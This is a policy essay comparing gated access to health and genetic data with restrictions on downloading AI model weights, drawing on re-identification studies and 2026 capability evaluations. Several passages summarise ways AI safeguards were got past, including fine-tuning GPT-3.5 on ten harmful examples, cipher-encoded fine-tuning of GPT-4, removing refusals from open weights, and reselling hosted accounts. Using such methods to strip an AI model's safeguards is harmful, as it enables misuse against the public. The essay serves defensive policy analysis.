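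An interface can also leak a small part of the model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small, older OpenAI models by sending carefully chosen queries, for less than $20. They didn't get the rest of the weights, and a host can make the attack much harder by returning less detailed information with each answer. A larger concern is that someone could use a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose.

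Hosted fine-tuning lets a hospital, for example, teach a model its own terminology without downloading the weights. The hospital uploads examples, the host trains the model on them, and the hospital sends questions to the new version. The host can inspect the examples and test the new version before making it available.

These checks have the same weakness as an output check, because users can disguise what they upload. In 2023 researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples, which a filter might catch. In 2024 another team taught GPT-4 a simple cipher and then trained it on harmful examples written in that cipher, so each one looked like nonsense to a reviewer. The altered model would answer dangerous questions in the cipher. But the host still had the weights and could delete the altered version as soon as it discovered the trick.

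Protected infrastructure most resembles a secure environment for health data. The researcher sends code to the machines that hold the weights and receives only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project led from Northeastern University, already works roughly like this for large open models. Its purpose is to share expensive hardware rather than to protect the weights, which anyone can download. But it shows that researchers can study a model's internal activity without their own copy.

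Weights are in one respect easier to keep on a host's system than health records, because a thief needs nearly all of them. If the system lets out no more than one gigabyte a day, removing the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than two years. Rounding the weights to four bits each would cut this to about 200 days, which still gives the host plenty of time to notice. The 62.5 kilobytes of diagnoses would get out in a moment under the same limit.

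The same limit would inconvenience honest researchers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which passes on 16,384 numbers for every word or part of a word. At two bytes per number, each word or part of a word takes about 4 megabytes, so a gigabyte would hold the internal activity for only about 250 of these. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis on the host's machines and take away summaries. This would restrict them, but much less than having no access to the internal activity at all.

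Most misuse research doesn't require downloading the weights. The strongest argument for allowing downloads is independence, because a developer that hosts all the research on its model can see what its critics are working on and shut them out. An outside body could run the protected system instead, which would reduce this problem but create another place from which the weights could leak.

### Trusted access and resold accounts

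In 2026 developers began to combine vetting with hosted access for models that are good at finding software flaws. In February OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, through which security professionals who verify their identity can get help with work that the ordinary safeguards might block. Companies can also apply on behalf of a team. In April Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software.

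Applicants to use a model on the host's own system go through some of the same checks as applicants to download its weights, but wrongly approving someone does less harm because the host can withdraw access the same day.

Hosting a model doesn't ensure that only the approved person uses the account. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The account holder may have sold the login, or a thief may have stolen it.

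In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had accessed its hosted AI services with credentials that Microsoft customers had left exposed online. The group altered what the services would do and resold access to others, who made harmful images. The customers were genuine, so better vetting of them wouldn't have helped.

Accounts on the host's system can be resold, which is the same problem UK Biobank had with borrowed logins, but a resold account is less durable than a copy of the weights. If the host has a 10 per cent chance each day of spotting a resold account, the account will last ten days on average before the buyer has to find another. The host also has a record of what the buyer asked. Someone who buys a copy of the weights pays once and leaves no record with the developer.

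Resellers can make detection harder by mixing many customers' requests in one account or spreading one customer's requests across many accounts. Accounts in a trusted-access programme would be especially valuable because they have fewer restrictions. A host can respond by requiring a physical security key at login, limiting each account to registered devices and checking whether its use fits the work the applicant described. The check on use matters most, because an approved user who wants to help a buyer can get around the key and device requirements by running the buyer's requests personally. This check works only while the attacker needs the hosted model, since the open models in the British warning can be used without an account that a host could close.

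## What protects people after a leak

Someone who obtains leaked health records still has to work out whose they are, because custodians remove names and other direct identifiers before release. A leaked model likewise keeps the safeguards its developer trained into it.

Removing names protects people well against casual browsing, but much less well against someone who is looking for a particular person and already knows a few facts about them.

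### What UK Biobank takes out

UK Biobank withholds names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers. It also leaves out less obvious clues, such as rare occupations, the hospital that treated someone and the free text in medical notes, and it blurs the faces in brain scans. Researchers who need locations normally get a one-kilometre square or a small census area, but never both, because together they could narrow down where someone lives. For people in sparsely populated places, the square is ten kilometres wide.

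Researchers still receive a detailed history of each participant's health. They need that detail to study disease, but it also makes the records distinctive. Genetic sequences are the most distinctive, since hardly anyone shares theirs with another person. UK Biobank considers the practical risk from them fairly small, because anyone trying to identify a participant would need a second, named sequence from the same person.

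### The governor's hospital record

In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency that insured state employees shared their hospital records without names but with each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* describes the calculation that made Sweeney suspicious as a graduate student. With 365 birthdays, two sexes and a lifespan of about 78 years, there are 56,940 combinations, but an average American postcode has about 25,000 people. If people were spread evenly across the combinations, about 64 per cent would have a combination that no one else shared.

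Sweeney tested this in 1997 on the state's governor, William Weld, whose birth date and address were public. She bought the list of 54,805 registered voters in Cambridge for $20. Only one voter had Weld's birth date, sex and postcode, and only one hospital record matched them. The result influenced the US health privacy rule known as HIPAA. Under its standard method for removing identifiers, hospitals and insurers give only the year of a date and at most the first three digits of a postcode.

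Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects that the voter list covered only about 55 per cent of the city's residents, so the hospital record could have belonged to an unregistered man with Weld's birthday and postcode. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that postcode. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)<sup>173</sup>, or about 62 per cent.

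Weld had also collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony. Newspapers reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis, so anyone could have recognised his record without the voter list. Barth-Jones concludes that we can infer little about ordinary patients from the case.

This is a fair criticism of the 1997 match, but ordinary patients appear in newspapers too. Sweeney later paid $50 for a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in Washington State in 2011 and compared it with local news stories, mostly about road accidents and assaults. She matched 35 of 81 stories (43 per cent) to exactly one record each, and an independent third party confirmed every match.

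Washington State then restricted access to the data. Anyone can still download summary tables, or pay $50 and sign an agreement for a version with less detail, but only applicants who pass a review can get the full file.

### How few details it takes

A leaked dataset usually covers only part of the population, which gives the people in it some protection. UK Biobank's volunteers make up less than 1 per cent of the British population, so a record that matches someone's neighbour may belong to a stranger.

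Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested how much protection this gives. They built a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each characteristic is and which ones tend to occur together, then estimates the chance that only one person in the whole population has a given combination. They tried it on 210 populations drawn from censuses and surveys. When the model estimated at least a 95 per cent chance that a record was unique, it was wrong about 7 per cent of the time on average, even after learning from a 1 per cent sample.

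The model estimated a 58 per cent chance that Weld's combination was unique, close to Barth-Jones's figure. The chance that Sweeney had identified the right man was higher, at 77 per cent, because a match can be correct even if two people fit. Also knowing that Weld had five children would have raised it to 99.8 per cent.

Rocher and colleagues' best-known figure is that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. The calculation appears to cover the people of Massachusetts, though the result would probably be similar elsewhere. More importantly, the figure holds only if the searcher knows all 15 details and the dataset records them correctly. People move house, forms contain mistakes, and few outsiders know 15 such facts about anyone. The figure is a good reason not to call detailed records anonymous, but it doesn't predict how many people a searcher would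 identify in practice.

A custodian can lower the risk by making the records less detailed. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes how researchers did this to the insurance claims of 113,000 patients for a public competition. Their own simulated attack on the less detailed records correctly identified 0.84 per cent of patients, or about 950 people. They expected that matching the records against California's voter list would identify fewer than one person.

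These results depend on the attacks that the researchers thought of. Sweeney makes this criticism of a different study, whose researchers had only repeated her 1997 approach on better-protected records. Coarsening also removes detail, and UK Biobank could not coarsen its records very far without making them unsuitable for much of the research they are meant to support.

### One person in a pool of DNA

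Genetic studies publish summary statistics, such as how common each genetic variant is among patients with a disease. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that an average over hundreds of people can reveal information about one of them, which researchers had for years assumed was impossible.

Each person's DNA pulls the group's average towards their own variants. The pull is too small to notice at a single position in the genome, but over half a million positions the pulls add up, while random differences mostly cancel out. Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from more than 200 people and could tell whether a particular person's DNA was present, even when it made up less than 0.1 per cent of the mixture. They were mainly interested in crime scenes, but they pointed out that published statistics could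 reveal a person's presence in the same way.

NIH removed its summary files from public view on 25 August, four days before the paper appeared (NIH, 2008). The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access* reported that the Wellcome Trust and the Broad Institute, a genetics centre in Massachusetts, had done the same. The paper's senior author, David Craig, said the danger sounded "kind of farfetched". Elizabeth Nabel, who helped lead NIH's oversight of such data, also thought a privacy violation was unlikely, but said NIH wanted to "err on the side of caution", according to Open Access News (2008).

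NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) emphasise that a searcher can do this only if they already have the person's genetic data. The searcher would learn whether the person was in the study, and perhaps whether that person was in the group with the disease. That could matter a great deal if the disease carries a stigma, but few people have both a stranger's genome and a reason to check.

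NIH kept the files behind an application for more than ten years. In November 2018 it announced it would reopen most of them, and the change took effect in May 2019. Green (2018) explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that the statistics were useful for research and patient care, and that NIH knew of no case outside research in which someone had used them to show that a person took part in a study. An institution can still restrict a study's statistics if, for example, the participants come from a small, isolated community.

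There are no known cases, more likely because hardly anyone wanted to try than because the restriction worked. Journals kept publishing summary statistics throughout, and other groups built popular public databases of them, so anyone determined to try had plenty of material. It was reasonable for NIH to be cautious in 2008, when nobody knew whether people would try, and to relax the rule after a decade of experience.

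### From a genome to a surname

Fathers pass their Y chromosome to their sons, and in many countries they usually pass on their surname too. Hobby genealogists publish Y-chromosome data alongside surnames. In *Identifying personal genomes by surname inference* (2013), Melissa Gymrek, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used this link, and only free, public websites, to recover surnames from genomes that had no names attached. A surname doesn't identify a man by itself, but it can when combined with his age and the state he lives in.

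Gymrek and Erlich identified 50 people from 32 men's genomes in a public research collection, according to Scientific American's *A Hacked Database Prompts Debate about Genetic Privacy*. The total was higher than 32 because identifying one man could also reveal relatives who had given DNA. NIH responded by removing participants' ages from public view, but it left the genomes online.

Surname matching doesn't work on everyone. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* cites a success rate of 10 to 14 per cent among white American men, using the two largest genealogy websites. Shariati Samani, Elliot and Brass, in *Challenges in Genomic Privacy*, examined the method in Britain and found the original results much less clear-cut than their publicity suggested. Even when the method works, a common surname such as Smith does little to identify someone.

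### The Guardian's test

In March 2026 The Guardian found a UK Biobank volunteer's record in data that researchers had accidentally exposed on GitHub, using only a birth month, a birth year and details of one operation, all supplied by the volunteer.

A rough calculation shows why so little was needed. UK Biobank's participants were born over about 400 months. The table assumes a file of 400,000 people and an operation that one in 20 of them had at some point in 20 years. The one-in-20 rate and the 20-year period are both invented.

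| What the searcher knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| The person is in the file | 400,000 |
| Birth month and year | About 1,000 |
| Which operation they had | About 50 |
| The year of the operation | Two or three |
| The month of the operation | Usually one |

UK Biobank disputed that the test showed a failure. Collins told participants that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". He argued that to identify someone, a searcher needs matching information from another source, and that the volunteer had chosen to provide it.

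The volunteer's cooperation made the test ethical, but the match was possible without it. A relative, an employer or a former partner may know when someone was born and when they had an operation, and many people post about surgery online. Anyone who finds the record can read the rest of it, including diagnoses the person has told nobody about. Rocher and Morley add that, under guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, records count as personal data if someone could identify people in them using public sources and ordinary investigative methods.

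UK Biobank's June report was more cautious than Collins had been, but not consistently. The covering letter told participants that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information". The Guardian had just identified someone indirectly, so the claim can't be true in any ordinary sense. Later in the report, the committee conceded that there is little hard evidence on the risk. It recommended a statistical study that takes account of rare diseases, remote postcodes, social media and the latest AI models.

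The campaign group medConfidential exaggerates in the other direction when it writes in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) that someone who knows "anything" about a person can read the rest of their health record. One fact is rarely enough. In the example above, knowing only the birth month and year would leave about 1,000 candidates.

### Recorded harm

Nearly all the known re-identifications of health and genetic records are demonstrations by researchers or journalists. Sweeney looked for reported privacy violations involving state hospital databases and found none. She also cites a review that found only 14 published re-identification attacks of any kind and counted 11 of them as demonstrations or risk assessments. UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation.

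These findings are somewhat reassuring, because the records have been around for a long time and many people have had copies. But victims would have trouble noticing misuse. Someone turned down for a job is unlikely to suspect that the employer found them in a hospital file, and Sweeney points out that it is unclear where they would report it. Some employers have had a motive to look for medical information. In a 1996 survey of large American companies, a third of the 84 that replied said they used employees' medical records in decisions about hiring, firing or promotion.

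Re-identification has harmed people in other kinds of data. In 2021 a senior official of the Catholic Church in the United States resigned after a newsletter, The Pillar, matched commercially available location data from a dating app, which contained no names, to his phone. The newsletter had a particular person in mind, as would probably anyone who misused leaked health records. The risk is therefore low for the typical participant and much higher for a politician or someone in a bitter custody dispute.

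### Safeguards inside a model

Anyone who holds the weights can train away a model's refusals, and *Beyond the Binary* says this costs little. Even well-meaning users can weaken the refusals by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

Refusal training is a weaker safeguard than removing names from a health dataset. Someone trying to identify a participant in that dataset has to find the name elsewhere, and finding one name doesn't expose the other participants. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous ability, and once one person removes the safeguard, they can post the altered copy for everyone.

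Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can still protect people after a leak, because the model never learns it. EvolutionaryScale left viruses out of the training data for its small protein model. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, a careful test of this approach in language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

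The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on tests of the dangerous subjects and about as well on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models also resisted further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of material that had been filtered out, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

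That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used to train the models. Someone with enough of the right text and a moderate budget could presumably go further than the researchers did. This would still be harder than removing a model's refusals, because they would have to collect the text first.

Results from other filtering studies vary. Also in August 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data had removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with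 1/7,000 of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

Filtering has also proved partly reversible in biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. In November 2025, James Black and colleagues showed that further training could restore a modest amount of the missing ability. On one worrying task, the model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

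O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. This matters more now that models routinely search the web and read documents as they work. Filtering also doesn't help when a dangerous skill is the same as a useful one. A developer can leave papers on enhancing viruses out of the training data, but a model that is good at fixing software flaws has to be good at finding them, and writing a fraudulent letter takes the same language skills as writing an honest one.

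### How the barriers age

Removing names protects people less as time passes, because outsiders gain more information to compare with the leaked file. Genetic data are the clearest example. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes how researchers in 2018 identified an anonymous woman in a study through relatives who had uploaded their DNA to a genealogy website. Such a database needs to cover only about 2 per cent of a population to contain a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in that population. American police used the same method that year to find a murderer who had escaped them for decades.

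The need to already have someone's genome before searching for them also protects people less than it did in 2008. Consumer testing companies now hold a large share of all human genetic data. *The challenges of maintaining genetic privacy* (Carmi, 2020) discusses two studies suggesting that a determined person could extract other people's data from some genealogy databases without permission.

AI reduces the work of identifying people. In February 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that language models could match anonymous online accounts to their owners using what the owners had written. When nine in ten of the models' matches were right, they found up to 68 per cent of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. The study used online posts, not medical records, but a searcher who wants to know when someone had an operation would start with the same kind of posts.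 Barth-Jones argued in 2012 that checking every candidate would take a lone searcher too long, but that part of his argument has weakened the most since then.

Some leaked data about participants becomes less harmful with time. Addresses go out of date, and an employer may no longer care about a diagnosis from 2010. But a genome doesn't go out of date, and it also reveals something about the person's children. A custodian can't remove detail from a leaked copy, so it should decide how much detail to release based on what someone searching the data could do in 20 years.

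A model's safeguards also weaken over time, as people find better ways to remove them and hardware gets cheaper. But the harm that a leaked model adds usually shrinks, because open models catch up. Few people today would want a leaked copy of the 2023 LLaMA, for example. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

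Health records don't become obsolete like this, and a second leak about the same people makes the first one worse because a searcher can combine them. Specialised biological models may fall in between, since a tool with no open equivalent could remain the best available for years. If its developer filtered the training data, the missing material would probably get easier to supply during that time, as more sequences and less carefully filtered models became public.

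## Whether the evidence on data applies to model weights

*Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers limiting downloads of powerful models follow the example of dbGaP and UK Biobank, which it says "ensure that only trusted users gain access". Pesta's approvals and the sale listings show that "ensure" is much too strong. Even an accurate account of the repositories wouldn't settle whether requiring approval limits misuse of weights, because although the forms and contracts are alike, different people want the files and a leak has different consequences.

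### Who wants a copy, and why

Many of the known misusers of health data were researchers or worked with them. Pesta wanted to publish, and he was caught because he did. A fraudster who wants a language model would not be publishing papers or risking a professorship. Checking publications and threatening careers worked tolerably well for data but would do little to stop fraudsters, which counts against gating weights.

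Feldman and colleagues give a reason why biology might be different. Most designs from a biological AI tool have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an employer or collaborators. Someone who wanted to misuse such a tool would therefore be more likely to have, as Pesta did, a job to lose and colleagues who might notice. But those ties would also make them look like a legitimate applicant to a reviewer, as Pesta did.

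Leak rates for data are also a poor guide to leak rates for model weights. UK Biobank's records mostly reached GitHub by accident, as small files mixed in with code. Accidental leaks of large models should be rarer, because GitHub refuses ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes and hardly anyone would upload an 810-gigabyte model by mistake. Deliberate leaks may well be more common, because far more people want a free copy of a good language model than want the hospital diagnoses of half a million strangers.

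### What a leak gives away

Probably the most important difference between data and weights is that a leak of weights releases the whole model, whereas a data leak may release only part of a collection. This difference counts against gating weights. When UK Biobank's records appeared on GitHub, most of the collection remained restricted. The files didn't include the brain scans, and nobody had been able to download the whole genome sequences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites LLaMA as evidence that restrictions on who may use a model are so hard to enforce that the weights may in effect be public.

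Leaked weights are harder to use than leaked records, though, because a large model requires powerful hardware and some skill. This obstacle is shrinking for language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). The obstacle is larger in biology, where the hard part is obtaining materials and making the design work after the computing is done. These difficulties make a leak less worrying, but they protect the public whether or not the developer vets anyone, so they aren't evidence that vetting works.

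A language model goes out of date much sooner than a genome, so restrictions on access to its weights don't have to work for as long. UK Biobank's twelve years of downloads were therefore a much harder test than most developers would face, and restrictions that would eventually fail might still last until the model is out of date.

Rapid progress also produces substitutes. A person who wants help writing scam emails can choose from many models, but someone who wants a particular patient's hospital record cannot use another patient's instead.

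### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have each measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones in 2026. They generally find the most recent closed model that an open model can match and count the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones that needed only some technical background to ones that needed more than ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months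 behind on the long attack. In 2025 AISI had mostly found gaps of six to ten months.

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The table lists these estimates with others from the same year.

| Evaluator | Open model | What it tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
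| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The evaluators used different tests, so the differences between rows don't show a trend. An average can also hide a sudden jump by the closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Two of those, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances AISI had ever recorded.

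Still, the open models are capable enough for serious misuse. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The safeguards on open models also aren't much of an obstacle. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI asked again. One attempt to attack a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with that model, compared with $85 for the closed models AISI tested it against.

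Gating a language model no better than these will therefore prevent almost no misuse. Gating matters for a model that is clearly ahead of the open ones, but the leading companies mostly keep such models on their own systems and don't offer downloads. So gated downloads of general language models have only a narrow use in 2026.

### The case for gates

Carter and Butchello's most direct argument is that checking users makes illegitimate use less likely. Feldman and colleagues argue that it makes misuse harder. Both claims can hold even if some people get past the checks. Having to invent a university affiliation and wait two weeks for a reply would plausibly deter someone acting on impulse out of a grudge, but nobody has measured this effect.

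A gate can also delay misuse. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models how controls weaken over time even if nobody changes the rules. Once one company has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and methods make it cheaper to reproduce, so more people can afford it. Sytsma recommends using the time to protect whatever else a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability, because those things may stay scarce for longer. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many months of delay a particular gate would provide.

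Six months is more useful in some fields than in others. Software companies can find and fix many flaws in that time, but a government could hardly build a vaccine factory.

A third benefit is the record of who received a copy. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) suggests that identity checks could let investigators trace misuse to a particular user. This could work well for a hosted model, but if unmarked weights leak, a list of the people who downloaded them only narrows the search for the source.

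Carter and Butchello also argue that managed access makes other safeguards possible, such as monitoring and built-in guardrails, which anyone can avoid or remove after an open release. Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI's biosecurity programme, similarly says that managed access stops people from easily removing a model's security features, and would apply it "in a targeted way to the most powerful models", according to NTI.

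The argument about safeguards is strong for hosted access but weak for gated downloads, because approved users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights.

Some people who worry about releasing weights would presumably find an approval requirement inadequate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, told the US government in 2024 that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that it is safe. MIRI (2024) thought that models at the time probably met this standard, but was concerned about future ones. For a dangerous model, an approval requirement alone wouldn't meet the standard, since any approved user could leak the weights.

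### The case against them

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that keeping a capability from the public relies on a single chokepoint and gains a few months at most. When that chokepoint fails, they say, a society that has neglected its other defences is worse off. They would rather put the effort into software patching, screening orders for synthetic DNA and other measures that work whichever model an attacker uses.

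Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticise government restrictions, so part of their argument doesn't apply to a developer that voluntarily checks applicants. For instance, they fear that governments would need ever more power to keep a restriction working. But their point about the single chokepoint does apply. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and Sytsma agrees that defences matter more in the long run. Their disagreement is mostly about whether restrictions would help for long enough to justify the effort.

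The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy group, told the US government that restricting models with widely available weights would do little about the risks and would slow innovation. It compared the idea with past attempts to control encryption. The comparison works better for general language models than for tools that design pathogens, because encryption protects nearly everyone who shops or banks online, while few people need to design a virus.

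In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons. Most studies hadn't shown how much risk open models added to what people could already do with closed models or a web search. The evidence on hacking is now considerably stronger, but it shows that open models as a group add risk, and gating one more model of similar quality would hardly change that risk.

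Sceptics also object that gates burden the wrong people, including honest developers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, explains that these committees took years to start rewarding researchers for open-source software. Most still wouldn't give much credit for a model that people have to apply for. A small laboratory that gates its model would take on extra work and get less recognition.

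Restricting access can also hurt honest users. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who selects researchers by their expertise may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that exclusive access could entrench inequality, though it also raises concerns about giving everyone a system that could teach non-experts to make a pandemic virus.

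Feldman and colleagues reply that the burden is minimal, since researchers already need approval for grants and laboratory work, and banks check every customer without halting payments. But the burden may not have been minimal for the dbGaP users who waited three or four months for their first dataset. Approval can be quick, but only if someone pays for enough staff to handle the applications.

### An illustrative calculation

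The share of misuse that a gate prevents is roughly *u* × *b* × *q*, where *u* is the share of would-be misusers who have no open substitute and *b* is the share the gate blocks. The model is worth misusing for some period, and *q* is the share of that period that passes before a public leak.

All the values in the table are invented.

| Situation | *u* | *b* | *q* | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
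| Half have a substitute; the weights leak early | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Half have a substitute; the weights leak late | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 41% |
| Language model with close open rivals | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4% |
| Biological model with no open equivalent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| The same biological model, but half of the would-be misusers pass vetting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 41% |

Because the formula multiplies the three shares, a gate that does badly on one of them does badly overall. Even excellent vetting prevents little misuse if the model leaks in a week or a good free alternative exists.

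The formula assumes that attempts at misuse are spread evenly over the period and that a public leak gives everyone a copy at once. It also assumes that nobody blocked by the gate gets a private copy from a friend, and that a substitute works just as well as the model. A substitute may be somewhat worse, so denying someone the better model could still reduce the harm they do.

The formula also treats the three shares as independent, which can be misleading about timing. Suppose a model is worth misusing for a year, nobody has a substitute for the first six months, and then an equally good open model appears. This makes *u* 0.5. If the gated weights leak at the same moment, *q* is also 0.5, and with *b* at 0.9 the formula gives 23 per cent. But the leak adds no misuse, because a substitute is already available. The gate blocked 90 per cent of the misuse in the first six months, so it prevented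 45 per cent of the year's total. In a case like this it is better to multiply *b* by the share of the year before the leak or the substitute, whichever comes first. If the weights leaked after one week, as LLaMA's did, the gate would prevent less than 2 per cent.

Approving more users lowers *q*. If each user has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights, and leaks happen independently and at random times, then with 100 users an average of 63 per cent of the first year passes before a leak. With 1,000 users, the average is 10 per cent. If *u* stays at 0.5 and *b* at 0.9, the gate would prevent 28 per cent of misuse with 100 users and 4.5 per cent with 1,000.

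Finally, the formula counts people rather than harm. If a gate blocks 90 of 100 would-be misusers, but the ten who get through would cause half the harm, it prevents only the other half. This could easily happen, because the people best able to pass vetting may also be the most capable.

### Biological models trained on scarce data

Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, said in an interview with Lawfare that AI in biology could be dangerous because it could help novices do what only experts can do now, or extend what experts can do. A general language model is better suited to helping novices, since it can explain each step in plain English. A specialised biological model often produces sequences or scores that mean little to an untrained person, so it mostly helps experts.

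Gates could prevent the most misuse on specialised models, because such models may have no open substitute. But the experts who could misuse them are also the most likely to have real credentials, as in the last row of the table.

Whether a model has a substitute depends largely on its training data. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. AlphaFold 3 relies on data from those areas, and Biohub has already produced an open model that outperforms it. A model trained on one laboratory's unpublished experiments is much harder to reproduce.

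Carter and Butchello conclude from this that if a developer publishes a model's code and training data, anyone with enough computing power can train an equivalent, so restricting the weights achieves little unless training is very expensive. If the data aren't public, restricting access to them also restricts the model. One person they interviewed described biological AI tools as just a condensed form of the data they were trained on.

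Specialised models also lack the refusals that give language models some protection, though those refusals are easy to remove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

### Restricting the data instead

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling certain pathogen data before AI developers can train on them. Its Biosecurity Data Levels sort data by how much they might help a model learn something dangerous. The levels are related to laboratory biosafety levels only in name.

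| Level | Type of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes, proteins and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on download volume |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, physical security keys and marked copies |
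| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approved use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with further checks |

The rules would apply only to new data. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, and her colleagues estimate that the rules would restrict about 1 per cent of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. An independent board would define the categories, and researchers would get a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included these provisions because scientists have complained that NIH's data access committees can take months and sometimes seem arbitrary. Unlike many American research rules, the proposed rules would also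 cover privately funded laboratories.

The evidence for the proposal comes from models whose developers left viruses out of the training data. Evo 2 and ESM3 both did worse on tasks involving viruses as a result. James Black's team later restored some of Evo 2's ability, but it had to obtain suitable sequences to do so. If the most dangerous data were out of reach, a developer could release a filtered model openly with less concern about what others might add.

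Restricting data has the clearest advantage when the data are new and expensive to produce, and many groups could train a model on them. If 20 groups each released a model through their own gate, and each gate had a 90 per cent chance of holding for a year, the chance that all 20 held would be only 12 per cent, assuming they were independent. Controlling the data requires only one gate, but if the custodian sends copies to all 20 groups, any of them could leak the data. That is why the secure environment required at levels 3 and 4 matters. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from taking away the weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data.

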